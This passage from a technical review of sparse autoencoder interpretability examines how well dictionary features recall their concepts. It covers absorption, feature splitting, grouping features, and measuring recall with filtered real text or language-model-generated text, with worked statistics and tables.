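The Tree SAE's rule can also lower the recall of a child's feature. If the parent's feature fires on only 90% of the cases of a child concept, the child's feature can't fire on more than 90% of them either. In an ordinary dictionary, absorption causes only the parent to miss cases. Missed cases make the reconstruction worse, so training discourages them, but the rule itself doesn't prevent them.

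Firing together is also a weak sign that two features are related. Cao and colleagues describe feature 1343 of a Tree SAE, which fires on expressions of time such as "today" and "morning". If its children are chosen only by how often they fire together with it, they include a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature fires on those words only weakly and for no apparent reason. In another Tree SAE, a feature with no discernible meaning fired on 20% of tokens, so it counted as a "parent" of most of the features that Cao and colleagues could interpret. By the definitions of precision and recall, a parent that fires on everything its children fire on may have gained recall at the expense of precision.

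They therefore propose a second condition, that the decoder directions of both features be similar to the direction of a probe trained to detect when the child's feature fires. The feature for political parties fails this test as a child of the time feature, while features for particular times pass. Tree SAEs had substantially more pairs that met both conditions than the other designs, though some of their assigned pairs still failed the second.

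Grandien and colleagues' results for H-SAE, another strict design, show that features can fire as parent and child without being related that way in meaning. H-SAE has 361 parent features with 16 children each, and a child can fire only when its parent is selected. Parents and children did fire together, so the dictionary would have scored highly on a measure that only checked whether the parent fires. But the children were usually no more specific than their parents, judging by the similarity of the images that activated them, and many had no clear interpretation. The activation strengths of parent and child were also poorly correlated.

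### Lower absorption and better recall

A dictionary with a better absorption score doesn't necessarily have features with much better recall, even for first letters. When a letter's main feature missed a token, Zhang, Lin and colleagues attributed the miss to absorption only 19% of the time. For a feature with 70% recall, removing all absorption and changing nothing else would raise recall to about 76%. If the measure undercounts absorption and the true share is twice as large, recall would still rise to only about 81%.

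First letters are also far easier to check than most concepts people want to monitor. The image experiments cover a much wider range of concepts, but they have no labels, so they show whether features fire together but not whether a feature fires when its concept is present.

*SAEBench* includes one broader test. For each of 35 labelled tasks, such as identifying a person's profession, the sentiment of a review or the language of a text, Karvonen and colleagues picked the single most relevant feature and measured how accurately it classified new examples. Matryoshka dictionaries did best here too in the usual range of L0, which is some evidence that their advantage extends beyond spelling. However, the best results overall came from standard ReLU dictionaries with 65,000 features and an L0 above 200, although this design had the worst absorption scores of the seven. The differences were small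 and the measure is noisy. Accuracy also combines missed cases with false alarms, so these results can't show which of the two a design reduced.

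## Feature splitting and groups of features that share a concept

*SAEBench* picks one feature for each of its 35 tasks, which disadvantages dictionaries that divide a concept among several features. Bricken and colleagues described such division in 2023 and called it feature splitting. A concept that had one feature in their narrowest dictionary had several more specific features in wider ones. These features can all be precise, but each has low recall for the original concept. Together they may cover it, if someone can work out which features to group.

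### How one feature becomes several

In the dictionary of 512 features, a single feature seemed to fire on every token of base64 text. The dictionary of 4,096 features had three base64 features, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. This distinction helps the model because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so after a single digit the next token is unlikely to be another digit.

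The third feature had no obvious rule. Bricken and colleagues worked out that it fires on base64 that decodes to plain text after noticing that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. Together, the three features seemed to cover everything the single feature had fired on. But the letter feature's exemplars are all base64, so a reader could easily label it "base64" without realising that it doesn't fire on single digits.

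In mathematical and scientific text, features in a narrower dictionary both split and merged to form the more specific features of a wider one, so feature splitting doesn't always produce a tree.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model contains many specific, closely related features, which a narrow dictionary represents with fewer, broader ones. If so, a wide enough dictionary would find the true features, and widening it further would not split them. But Dorrell finds that in an idealised version of the problem, widening the dictionary keeps dividing features until every direction in the data has its own. Feature splitting is therefore weak evidence that the model itself represents the resulting features as separate concepts.

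Other ways of decomposing a model may avoid splitting. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) tests VPD, a method that decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations. When the researchers allowed VPD more components, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The equivalent number grew with capacity for two kinds of transcoder, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. VPD therefore doesn't seem to keep dividing its components, but the count doesn't measure how much of a concept each one covers.

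### Features 7112 and 7657

Chanin and colleagues found a simple case of feature splitting in a layer 0 Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 105. Two of its features matched the "starts with L" probe. Feature 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case l, and feature 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital L. The exemplars of 7112 include the HTML tag "li", and those of 7657 include "LC, an aluminum boat".

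A feature for tokens that start with lower-case l and a feature for tokens that start with capital L should both do well in an intruder test, because each feature's exemplars share the same letter in the same case. But if 60% of the tokens that start with the letter are in lower case, even a perfect lower-case feature has a recall of only 60% for "starts with L", and a perfect capital feature has 40%.

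One exemplar for feature 7657 includes the phrase "latter's sister Louise". Since the feature responds to capitals, it should fire on "Louise" but not on "latter's", and a reader who notices this can narrow the label to "starts with a capital L". Chanin and colleagues don't think such a split is necessarily a problem, because both features are easy to identify. For some purposes, two features may even be more useful than one.

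### Counting splits

Chanin and colleagues searched for splits systematically using k-sparse probing, the first step in calculating their absorption rate. They trained an L1-penalized probe on all the features and selected the $k$ with the largest weights, for $k$ from 1 to 15. They counted a split whenever adding one more feature to the k-sparse probe raised its F1 score by more than 0.03.

In the layer 0 dictionary, going from one feature to two raised the F1 score for L by about 0.08, and each further feature added less than 0.01. For N, every added feature raised F1 by less than 0.01, so N has a single main feature. Any threshold on the F1 gain between 0.01 and 0.05 would separate the two letters. If two perfect detectors split L evenly, adding the second would raise F1 from 0.67 to 1, which is much more than the gain observed. The two L features therefore probably cover unequal shares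 of the concept, are imperfect detectors, or both.

In the Gemma Scope dictionaries of both widths, features for letters split more often as L0 fell, probably for the same reason that absorption increased. On "Louise", a general L feature and a feature for capitals would use two activations, while a feature for capital L would use only one.

Because of the 0.03 threshold, the method counts a feature as part of a split only if the feature covers enough of the concept. If all the features have perfect precision, the last one needed to complete a concept has to cover about 6% of it to raise F1 by 0.03. A feature for one word, such as "short", covers far less, so the method does not count it.

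*ESSI* (2026), a method for finding the features that represent a concept in image models, uses a different stopping rule. It keeps the smallest number of features, up to 64, with which a probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe trained on every feature. If a concept were scattered over 30 features that each improved the probe slightly, Chanin and colleagues' rule could stop after the first, while this one could keep all 30. The number of features found to share a concept therefore depends partly on the stopping rule.

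### Where splitting ends and absorption begins

Zhang, Lin and colleagues define a split as several narrower features whose inputs barely overlap and together make up the inputs of a broader feature. The broader feature can disappear. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a feature for punctuation marks that becomes separate features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving no feature for punctuation in general. In absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs that fit its concept.

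The main difference is whether a reader can predict the gaps. Once someone has found feature 7657, the boundary between it and 7112 is easy to state, and a reader can use it to predict how both features will behave on untested words. Knowing that feature 6510 misses "short" gives little information about which other S words it misses, and the label "starts with S" doesn't help predict any of them.

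Firing patterns alone don't separate splitting from absorption so clearly. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) gives an idealised model of each, and in both models every input that has the broad concept activates exactly one of the features. Splitting divides the concept into a few parts with natural names, whereas absorption leaves one large part with gaps where other features fire instead. Chanin and colleagues accordingly describe absorption as a problematic form of splitting.

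Some real cases fit neither description well:

- The boundary of the third base64 feature has a simple rule, but only someone who thought of decoding the strings would find it. Until then, its firing pattern looked arbitrary.
- The Arabic script feature's gap at the prefix "al-" is easy to state, but the label doesn't predict it. A sibling fills the gap, as in a split, but the gap is a single prefix, as in absorption.
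- In partial absorption, the general feature still fires weakly alongside the specific one, so the two don't divide the inputs between them.
- Feature 2108, which fires on "st" anywhere in a token, takes over about a tenth of the S tokens from feature 3477. This is a large piece with a natural name, but many of the feature's tokens don't start with S.

The k-sparse method might not count this last case as a split. Suppose feature 3477 has perfect precision, and a detector fires whenever either feature does. From Zhang, Lin and colleagues' counts, adding 2108 would raise recall from 77% to about 87%, but it would also add at least 240 false positives. The F1 score would rise by only about 0.02. (A probe can weight the two features, so it could do somewhat better than this simple rule.)

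### Joining features with "or"

The simplest way to turn a group of features into one detector is to have the detector fire whenever any member fires. Adding a member can never lower recall, but the effect on precision depends on how much the members overlap.

In an invented example, a concept has 1,000 cases, and two features each have a precision of 80% for it. Feature A fires on 480 of the cases and 120 other inputs, and feature B fires on 400 of the cases and 100 other inputs. No input without the concept activates both features.

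| | Cases found | False positives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 480 | 120 | 48% | 80% |
| B alone | 400 | 100 | 40% | 80% |
| A or B, no cases in common | 880 | 220 | 88% | 80% |
| A or B, 300 cases in common | 580 | 220 | 58% | 72.5% |

In the third row, a clean split, the features' false positives add up, but so do the cases they find, so the group's precision stays the same. In the fourth row, the features find many of the same cases, but their false positives differ. Suppose this group gains eight more features, each of which fires on 100 cases that A or B already covers and on 25 new inputs without the concept. Each added feature has a precision of 80%, but the group's recall stays at 58% and its precision falls to 58%.

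One remedy is to add features one at a time and only for the cases they newly cover. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) does this with human-annotated images. The method picks the feature that best matches the annotation, removes what that feature explains, and then looks for the best match to the rest. The eight extra features in the example would have nothing left to match.

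To choose each feature, the method uses the $F_\beta$ score, a version of F1 that favours precision when $\beta$ is below 1:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1 + \beta^2) \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A feature with 100% precision and 20% recall has an F1 of 0.33, while a feature with 50% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 0.50. With an F-score at $\beta$ = 0.5, which gives precision more weight, the first feature scores 0.56 and the second still scores 0.50. This weighting suits a group of features that share a concept, because other members can make up for one feature's low recall but can't remove its false positives.

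A group can also recover tokens that a single feature misses because of absorption. Combining feature 3477 with all the features that absorbed S tokens from it would raise recall from 77% to at least 93% but lower precision.

### The Game of Hidden Rules

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how fully groups of precise features cover a concept. Their network plays the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR), in which a player sorts objects into four buckets and learns only whether the game accepts each move. In their version, one of two hidden rules assigns each shape to a bucket. The network never receives the rule's name, so it has to try moves and change its approach when the game rejects one.

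They trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's internal activations and tested eight concepts: the four shapes and four buckets the network could choose. For each concept, they selected every feature whose precision reached a threshold. They measured how often at least one selected feature fired when the concept was present in 10,000 held-out samples. Raising the threshold from 30% to 98% shows how much recall depends on less precise features.

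| Concepts | Average recall over all thresholds | Recall at a threshold of 80% | Precision of the group at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 82.4% | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Buckets | 100% | 100% | 51.3% |
| All eight | 91.2% | 89.2% | 61.7% |

High recall at strict thresholds is evidence that precise features can cover a concept together. But the groups' precision is below the 80% required of each member. For the buckets, it is only about twice the 25% that a detector that always fired would average, since the network chooses one of four buckets each time. Tan and colleagues explain that many features may share the same correct cases but add different false positives, as in the invented example. Recall for the buckets stayed at about 100% even at the strictest thresholds, so many of the features admitted at 80% were probably unnecessary.

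The selection rule also sets no minimum on how often a feature must fire. A feature that fires only once, and happens to fire when the network picks the right bucket, has a measured precision of 100%. With thousands of features, some could enter a group this way. The training objective may have helped too, because it rewarded features that could be used to predict the network's choice of action. Tan and colleagues limit their strongest conclusion to this two-rule game and note that joining features with "or" can hide redundancy.

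A 2024 chess study, which Karvonen led before *SAEBench*, gives stronger evidence because the researchers chose features on one set of games and tested them on another. For each property of the board, they selected features with a precision of at least 95% and predicted the property whenever any of them fired. The best dictionaries scored 0.85, compared with 0.98 for linear probes and 0.01 for dictionaries trained on a network with random weights (reviewed in Shi, Li and colleagues, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026).

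A separate score for how well single features classified the properties was only 0.48. This score and the group score use different calculations, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the benefit of grouping. Easy cases can also inflate the group score. In an early layer where probes found little information about the board, the group score was 0.52 when the researchers included pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when they left them out.

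### Finding the group without labels

All of these methods need a named concept and data that show where it is present: the first letter of a token, an annotated image, a recorded move or the state of a chessboard. Exemplar tests don't need such labels. With labels, one can also measure a single feature's recall directly, without having to find the other features that share its concept to learn that it misses cases.

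One way to look for a group without labels is to compare decoder directions, since Bricken and colleagues found that conceptually similar features tend to have similar ones. Within one dictionary, this is more useful than looking for features that fire together, because the members of a clean split never do. Similar directions are only a clue, however, because they can reflect similar effects on the model's output, and they don't show which features belong to the concept a reader has in mind.

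Another approach is to compare the dictionary with a narrower one. In Suvorikova and colleagues' idealised split, the cosine similarity between the activations of the broad feature and those of one piece is the square root of the piece's share of the broad feature's total squared activation. A piece with a 25% share has a similarity of 0.5, and one with a 1% share only 0.1, so small pieces are easy to overlook.

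Bricken and colleagues avoided this by calculating the similarity only over tokens on which one of the two features fires, repeating the calculation for the other feature, and taking the larger result. In the idealised split, this gives a similarity of 1 for every piece, however small. They treated two features as related if the result exceeded about 0.4. For features that fire on the token "P" in different contexts, they found the group by inspection instead.

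A group of features that matches a broad feature covers the inputs that activate that feature, which may be only part of the concept. If the single base64 feature in the narrowest dictionary had missed some base64 strings, the three features matched to it could have missed the same ones, and comparing the dictionaries would not have revealed the omission.

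## Measuring recall by filtering real text for the concept

The most direct way to measure recall is to collect texts that contain the concept, chosen without looking at the feature, then run the model on them and count how often the feature fires. A program, a language model or a person has to decide which texts contain the concept, and any mistakes affect the measured recall.

### Concepts that a program can recognise

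For Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, Bricken and colleagues wrote scores that compare how likely a string is in that context with how likely it is in the training text as a whole:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

For DNA, the numerator treats the string as a random sequence of A, C, G and T, each with probability 1/4. For base64, it does the same with 64 characters. For Arabic and Hebrew, the program checks whether the characters belong to the right script.

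They report correlations between these scores and the features' activity, but no recall figures. The correlations were 0.80 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. If a feature and its concept are both rare and each is either present or absent, their correlation is roughly the square root of the product of precision and recall. With a precision of 81%, the Arabic correlation would then correspond to a recall of about 68%. This estimate is rough because the reported correlation also depends on how strongly the feature fires. The feature misses some tokens because the tokenizer often splits an Arabic character in two, and the feature typically fires only on the second part.

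Errors in the program also lower the correlations. When the DNA feature and the DNA score disagreed, the feature was usually right. For example, the program rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space. Rejecting valid strings makes the feature's precision look too low. The base64 program accepted hexadecimal strings, for which the dictionary has a separate feature, and this makes the base64 feature's recall look too low.

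*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to produce such programs for more features. The researchers asked language models to turn feature descriptions into regular expressions, which are patterns that a program can search for. About half of the features tested matched their patterns almost perfectly, with an F1 score of at least 99.5%. The other descriptions were too broad to varying degrees, so their patterns matched some text that the features missed. The check was informal, and it suits features that respond to particular strings.

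### Using Claude as the filter

In their 2024 note on recall in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Turner, Jermyn and Batson had Claude read the texts when the concept was more abstract. In the prompt, they gave Claude a text and a "potentially fuzzy concept" and asked it to consider how often the text mentioned or alluded to the concept and how central the concept was, then rate its relevance from 0 to 10. Claude only had to recognise the concept, not write a representative set of examples.

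They first tried the ratings on snippets that activated the relevant feature. Ratings from different versions of Claude seldom differed by more than two points, and manual checks were reassuring. But most snippets in a large corpus don't contain the concept, and testing only activating snippets reveals little about how often Claude would wrongly accept one that doesn't. Versions of the same model may also make the same mistakes, so they could agree on a wrong rating.

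Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for each of four concepts from Templeton and colleagues' study: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. Turner and colleagues ran each snippet within a 2,048-token context and counted the feature as firing if it was active on any token in the snippet.

This rule is lenient. If a snippet contains ten words related to the concept, and the feature has an independent 10% chance of firing on each, it would fire somewhere in the snippet 65% of the time.

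The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely for its feature's recall to be measured. The other three features did not activate on most of the snippets that contained their concept, including snippets that both Claude and human checkers considered highly relevant. Turner and colleagues show the exact values only in graphs, but "most" implies a recall below 50%.

The brain sciences feature missed a passage explaining that nerve fibres don't grow through a scar, naming several proteins that may hold them back, and describing the role of one in the development and repair of the central nervous system. Claude gave the passage a 10. The label "brain sciences" may be too broad, since the exemplars that Templeton and colleagues show for this feature are mostly about neuroscience books, courses and researchers. The transit feature missed a snippet in which someone asks when to bore a tunnel and when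 to blast it. An overly broad label explains this miss less well, because several of that feature's exemplars mention tunnels.

### Which features fired instead

For every feature in the dictionary, Turner and colleagues also counted the snippets rated 9 or higher that it fired on. The three features ranked somewhere in the top 0.1% to 10%. Even the top 0.1% is a large group, about 1,000 features in a dictionary of a million. A high rank also doesn't show that a feature is a good detector, since a feature that fired on every text would rank first.

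The most responsive features were a mixed group:

- For brain sciences, the top feature seemed to fire on descriptions of experimental methods in studies of human subjects, which were not always about the brain.
- For transit infrastructure, it was hard to interpret, and they labelled it "unknown".
- For tourist attractions, it was feature 11480 of the narrowest dictionary, which responds to the history of such places. It fired on every snippet with a rating of at least 9, but missed some when they lowered the threshold.

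The perfect score of feature 11480 needs a further test, because the researchers chose the feature after seeing the results. If there had been only ten snippets, a feature that fires on half of all such texts would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of firing on all ten, so we would expect about one in a thousand such features to do so by luck. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* reports a similar effect in image dictionaries, where the best match for a concept improved as the number of features grew, even when the dictionaries were untrained. Testing feature 11480 on new snippets would show how much of its score was due to selection.

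Turner and colleagues then looked for features that were active on tokens the original features had missed. One tended to fire very close to the word "brain", where the brain sciences feature was often inactive. These complementary features had some precision for the original concept, especially in the wider dictionary. When they plotted the 50 most responsive features against the highly rated snippets, different features were active on different blocks of snippets. This suggests the filter had collected several kinds of text that the model represents differently.

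As with feature splitting, one feature's low recall therefore doesn't show that the dictionary lacks the concept. But Turner and colleagues could not find a set of interpretable features that accounted for every clear instance. They suggest that, in the worst case, the dictionaries may not capture all of Claude 3 Sonnet's knowledge of these topics.

Anthropic asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. No one appears to have replicated them directly. Two months later, Chanin and colleagues noted that the little existing work on recall had found it worse than expected, but they measured recall for first letters, which can be checked without a judge. Tian and colleagues cite the filtering study but use generated text because it scales better.

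Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) made the closest later use of the method in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They had a language model label real texts for the concepts behind pairs of features, to check whether the concepts actually occurred together. They did not report recall, although their approach depends on it. For example, they compare two collections of documents by counting how many documents in each activate a given feature. If a feature had a recall of 30% in one collection and 60% in the other, the concept would seem twice as common in the second even if it were equally common in both. Jiang and colleagues reduce this risk by having a language model check the proposed differences directly.

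### How many snippets a rare concept needs

Filtering failed for the Golden Gate Bridge mainly because the sample was too small. If a concept appears in 1 in 10,000 snippets, finding 100 cases takes a million snippets on average. If each snippet is 128 tokens long, the judge has to read 128 million tokens and write its reasoning a million times.

Even then, the estimate is rough. With $n$ cases and a measured recall of $r$, the 95% interval is approximately

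$$r \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

For 100 cases and a recall of 50%, this is 50% ± 10 points, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Halving the width would take four million snippets. With the 160,000 snippets that Turner and colleagues used for each concept, the results would be:

| Prevalence of the concept | Snippets needed for 100 cases | Cases in 160,000 snippets | 95% interval from those cases, at 50% recall |
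|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,600 | 48% to 52% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 160 | 42% to 58% |
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 16 | 26% to 74% |
| 0.001% | 10,000,000 | 1.6 | too few cases |

One set of ratings for a concept can be used to test every feature in the dictionary, so the amount of rating work depends on the number of concepts, not the number of features. This helps someone who wants to find the best detector for harmful requests, but not someone who wants to know the recall of each of a million features for its own label, because almost every label would need a new set of ratings.

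A keyword search can spare the judge from reading most snippets, but it also discards indirect references to the concept, which are probably the cases the feature is most likely to miss.

### How errors in the filter change the result

A rare concept also makes the result very sensitive to false positives, the snippets that the filter accepts although they lack the concept. Let $q$ be the filter's precision, $R$ the feature's recall on the accepted snippets that do have the concept, and $f$ the rate at which the feature fires on those that don't. Then

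$$\text{measured recall} = qR + (1 - q)f$$

A precise feature almost never fires on snippets without the concept, so $f$ is close to zero and the measured recall is about $q$ times the true one. Suppose a million snippets contain 100 cases, the filter accepts all 100, and the feature has a recall of 90% and perfect precision:

| Share of other snippets wrongly accepted | Accepted with the concept | Accepted without it | Measured recall |
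|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 8% |

In the last row, the filter classifies 99.9% of all snippets correctly, yet an excellent feature appears to miss nearly every instance of the concept. If the concept were present in 1% of snippets, the same error rate would lower the measured recall only to 82%.

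*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) gives error rates for a language model used to judge whether texts were hateful. Compared with human labels, the judge had a recall of 91.8% and a precision of 81.7%. A filter with that precision would make a feature with 90% recall appear to have 74%. On a second set of texts, the judge's precision was lower, at 78.5%, because only about 26% of the texts were hateful, compared with 47% in the first set. The reported figures imply that it wrongly flagged a smaller share of the harmless texts in the second set, about 9% compared with 18% in the first.

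If a concept is present in 1 snippet in 10,000, a filter with 80% precision can accept no more than about 1 in 40,000 of the other snippets. Most random snippets are probably much easier to reject than the harmless texts in a hate speech benchmark, so a good judge may come far closer to that rate than 9% suggests. But a test on a few hundred snippets can't confirm an error rate that low.

False positives are fairly easy to remove afterwards, because a person only has to read the accepted snippets on which the feature is inactive. In the third row of the table, this means reading 110 snippets instead of a million, and 100 of them would not contain the concept. Turner and colleagues spot-checked highly rated snippets, and the passage about nerve fibres is clearly about neuroscience. False positives are therefore unlikely to explain most of the cases where a feature was inactive, though Turner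 and colleagues don't give an error rate for the filter.

Cases that the filter wrongly rejects are harder to find, and leaving them out can make recall look too high. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of 60 obvious cases and 30% of 40 passing mentions. Its recall over all 100 cases is 66%, but a filter that accepts only the obvious ones would give 90%. Requiring a rating of at least 9 could have this effect, because it tends to select snippets in which the concept is central. The three features did poorly even on these snippets, so their recall on passing mentions may be lower still.

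### Data with known labels

Artificial data avoid filter errors because the concepts present in each input are known exactly. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench*, the best dictionaries reached an F1 score of about 0.88, which implies an average recall of at least 79%, well above what Turner and colleagues found. Probes trained on the same activations did better, with a recall of 96.8% and a precision of 98.0% for the 4,096 most common concepts. The F1 score doesn't show how much of the gap between dictionaries and probes comes from missed cases rather than false positives. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that recall rose and precision fell as L0 increased, as in dictionaries trained on real language models. Filter errors therefore can't be the only reason sparser dictionaries have lower recall.

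For real images, human annotators have already done the filtering. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses photographs of birds, labeled for 312 attributes such as a striped belly, and of everyday scenes, labeled for the objects in them. On the bird photographs, even groups of up to three features had F1 scores well below those of probes, in all four dictionary designs and at every width from 128 to 4,096, so the activations contained information that the features did not capture, as with first letters.

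A feature can also score well on labelled data by responding to something that merely accompanies the concept. To test for this, the researchers edited images so that one attribute changed and the rest stayed the same. On the bird photographs, wider TopK dictionaries generally matched the human labels better, but beyond a fairly small width, their matched features responded less reliably to the edits. So some of the apparent recall in the wider dictionaries may come from features that track a bird's surroundings or its other markings.

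## Measuring recall with generated text

Tian and colleagues have a language model write the test texts, because filtering real text is impractical for a million features. They show it a feature's exemplars, ask for more texts of the same kind, and count how often the feature fires on the new texts. This takes one request per feature and no label. But the new texts imitate ones on which the feature already fires, so they may leave out the cases it misses.

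### From 15 exemplars to a score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model over 2 million tokens of text. Wherever the feature fires, cut out that token with the ten tokens before it and the ten after it.
2. Keep 15 of these exemplars: the ten with the strongest activations, and five sampled with probability proportional to activation.
3. Show the 15 exemplars to GPT-4.1 mini, with the active tokens marked, and have it write ten new texts.
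4. Run the original model and the dictionary on the new texts. The score is the share of them on which the feature fires.

Tian and colleagues call this score the feature's sensitivity, their word for recall. They prompt the language model to write new texts that keep every trait the exemplars share and vary only the traits that differ among them. In one example, the marked word in every exemplar is "resource", which appears in program code, a question about folders and a remark about computing costs. The new texts include a question about configuring a resource directory in a Python web application.

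Generation scoring tests a description by checking whether text written from it activates the feature. If such text fails to activate a neuron, the description must be wrong, because the neuron is part of the model. But a dictionary feature is only a learned approximation, so the fault could lie with the feature or the description, and a low score doesn't show which. *SAGE* (2025), for example, has a language model write sentences from a description and counts those that reach half the feature's highest activation among ten exemplars. A low score could mean that the description is too broad, that the feature doesn't fire on some cases it should, or that it fires on them too weakly.

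Leaving out the description also worked better in practice. In early experiments, Tian and colleagues found that adding automatically written descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, which they attribute to the descriptions being too general. Without a description, they argue, the test works as if they had a perfect explanation, "precise enough to generate indistinguishable examples but nothing broader".

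### Coherent features with low scores

Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 of the million features in a Gemma Scope dictionary with an L0 of 107. After they removed features that the method couldn't test fairly, 2,061 remained. Most of these scored high, but the scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

Tian and colleagues also gave each feature the explanation score from *SAEBench*, in which a judge classifies 14 windows of text. This score had a correlation of only 0.24 with sensitivity. That suggests the two measure different things, though noise must explain some of the low correlation, since the explanation score comes from 14 windows and the sensitivity score from ten texts. Some features had high sensitivity and a low explanation score. On inspection, they found most of these features interpretable and blamed the automated judge for the low scores.

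Of the 2,061 features, 1,347 had an explanation score of at least 0.9, meaning the judge classified at least 13 of the 14 windows correctly.

| Sensitivity score | Features | Share of the 1,347 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 1,265 | 93.9% |
| 0.5 or lower | 82 | 6.1% |
| 0.2 or lower (included in the row above) | 23 | 1.7% |

Most coherent features pass this test, and a small minority fail it badly. Chance can't explain the failures. If all 1,347 features had a 90% probability of firing on each text, and the texts were independent, only about two features would score 0.5 or lower. The texts aren't fully independent, because a single request produces all ten. A perfect score is less informative, since a feature with a 90% probability of firing on each text would still fire on all ten about 35% of the time.

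Eight of the coherent features did not fire on any of their ten texts. For three of the eight, Tian and colleagues suspect the problem is in the texts. These begin with the words meant to activate the feature, but features often depend on earlier words. In about 30% of all generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before the first marked one, and failures were more common in these texts. Most of these texts still activated the feature, so a lack of earlier context can explain individual low scores but probably not the overall pattern.

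### The blinded human check

A feature would also get a low score if the language model misunderstood the exemplars and wrote about something else. To check for this, Tian and colleagues had people compare 102 texts with the exemplars of the relevant feature. The study used only features with an explanation score of at least 0.9, since a low sensitivity score is most surprising for these. Each text was a generated text that had failed to activate the feature, another true exemplar, or a text generated for an unrelated feature. The annotators, who included one of the paper's authors, did not know which kind they were reading.

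| Kind of text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the exemplars, one text "unrelated" |
| True exemplar | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Generated for another feature | 16 | all "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

This is good evidence that the low scores do not come mainly from badly written texts. With only 24 true exemplars, the 83% is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, so we can't rule out a moderate difference in quality. But such a difference would not change the conclusion. If a feature fires on five of its ten texts and we discard 21% of the five failures as unfair tests, its score rises only from 50% to about 56%.

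Tian and colleagues also checked whether the language model had copied its examples by looking for runs of identical tokens ending at the active token. A generated text and an exemplar shared a run of at least five tokens in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for two exemplars of the same feature. For runs of at least two tokens, the figures were 20.8% and 18.0%. The language model therefore reused short phrases but seldom copied long passages.

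The human ratings measure visible similarity, which may not include the property that the feature tracks. For example, the base64 feature that fires only on encoded plain text would probably have failed to fire on many strings that people couldn't tell apart from its exemplars without decoding them.

### Width, L0 and the excluded features

Tian and colleagues then compared 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer, sampling 2,500 features from each. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Among dictionaries of the same width, sensitivity was higher in those with a higher L0, which agrees with what Chanin and colleagues found for first letters. Both trends remained when Tian and colleagues weighted the features so that every dictionary had the same distribution of firing rates. This controlled for the possibility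 that wider dictionaries scored lower only because their features fire at different rates.

They also report a decline with width in all seven designs from the *SAEBench* collection, at an L0 of about 80. The seven include Matryoshka dictionaries, for which the decline is surprising because their absorption scores hardly worsen with width. Most missed cases may have causes other than absorption, as they did for first letters, or the sensitivity score may reflect absorption poorly.

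Two filters excluded most of the widest dictionaries' features from the scores. A feature had to provide at least 15 exemplars in 2 million tokens, or one in about 133,000. It also had to fire on at least 90% of those exemplars after each was cut to about 21 tokens. In the Gemma Scope comparison, the share of features excluded rose from 51% at a width of 65,000 to 79% at a million.

The first filter removes rare features, and would almost certainly rule out most features in the widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The second removes features that depend on a longer context, which is a reasonable precaution because a feature that doesn't fire on its own shortened exemplars would probably also fail on short generated texts. But a feature for harmful requests, the kind that motivates the study, might need more than ten preceding tokens to distinguish a request from a quotation or a news report.

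For the *SAEBench* dictionaries, Tian and colleagues give average sensitivity before and after applying the second filter. These are some of the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Dictionaries | Before filtering | After filtering | Features excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 features, all designs | 0.918 | 0.984 | 20% |
| About 16,000 features, all designs | 0.875 | 0.982 | 29% |
| About 65,000 features, P-anneal | 0.893 | 0.986 | 25% |
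| About 65,000 features, TopK | 0.820 | 0.979 | 41% |
| About 65,000 features, Matryoshka | 0.776 | 0.979 | 50% |

Before filtering, the average falls from 0.918 at the smallest width to about 0.83 across the seven designs at the largest. After filtering, it falls from 0.984 to about 0.981. Nearly all of the decline in this collection therefore comes from features that the filter removes, and the remaining decline for Matryoshka dictionaries is very small. These averages combine different L0 values, whereas the comparison of designs held L0 near 80. The Gemma Scope result is stronger because the decline remained after filtering at every cutoff that Tian and colleagues tried.

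It is unclear which column better represents the dictionaries. The unfiltered figures count a feature as insensitive when it may only have needed more context. The filtered figures leave out the features most likely to fail, so they don't measure those features' recall.

### Why an absorbed feature can pass

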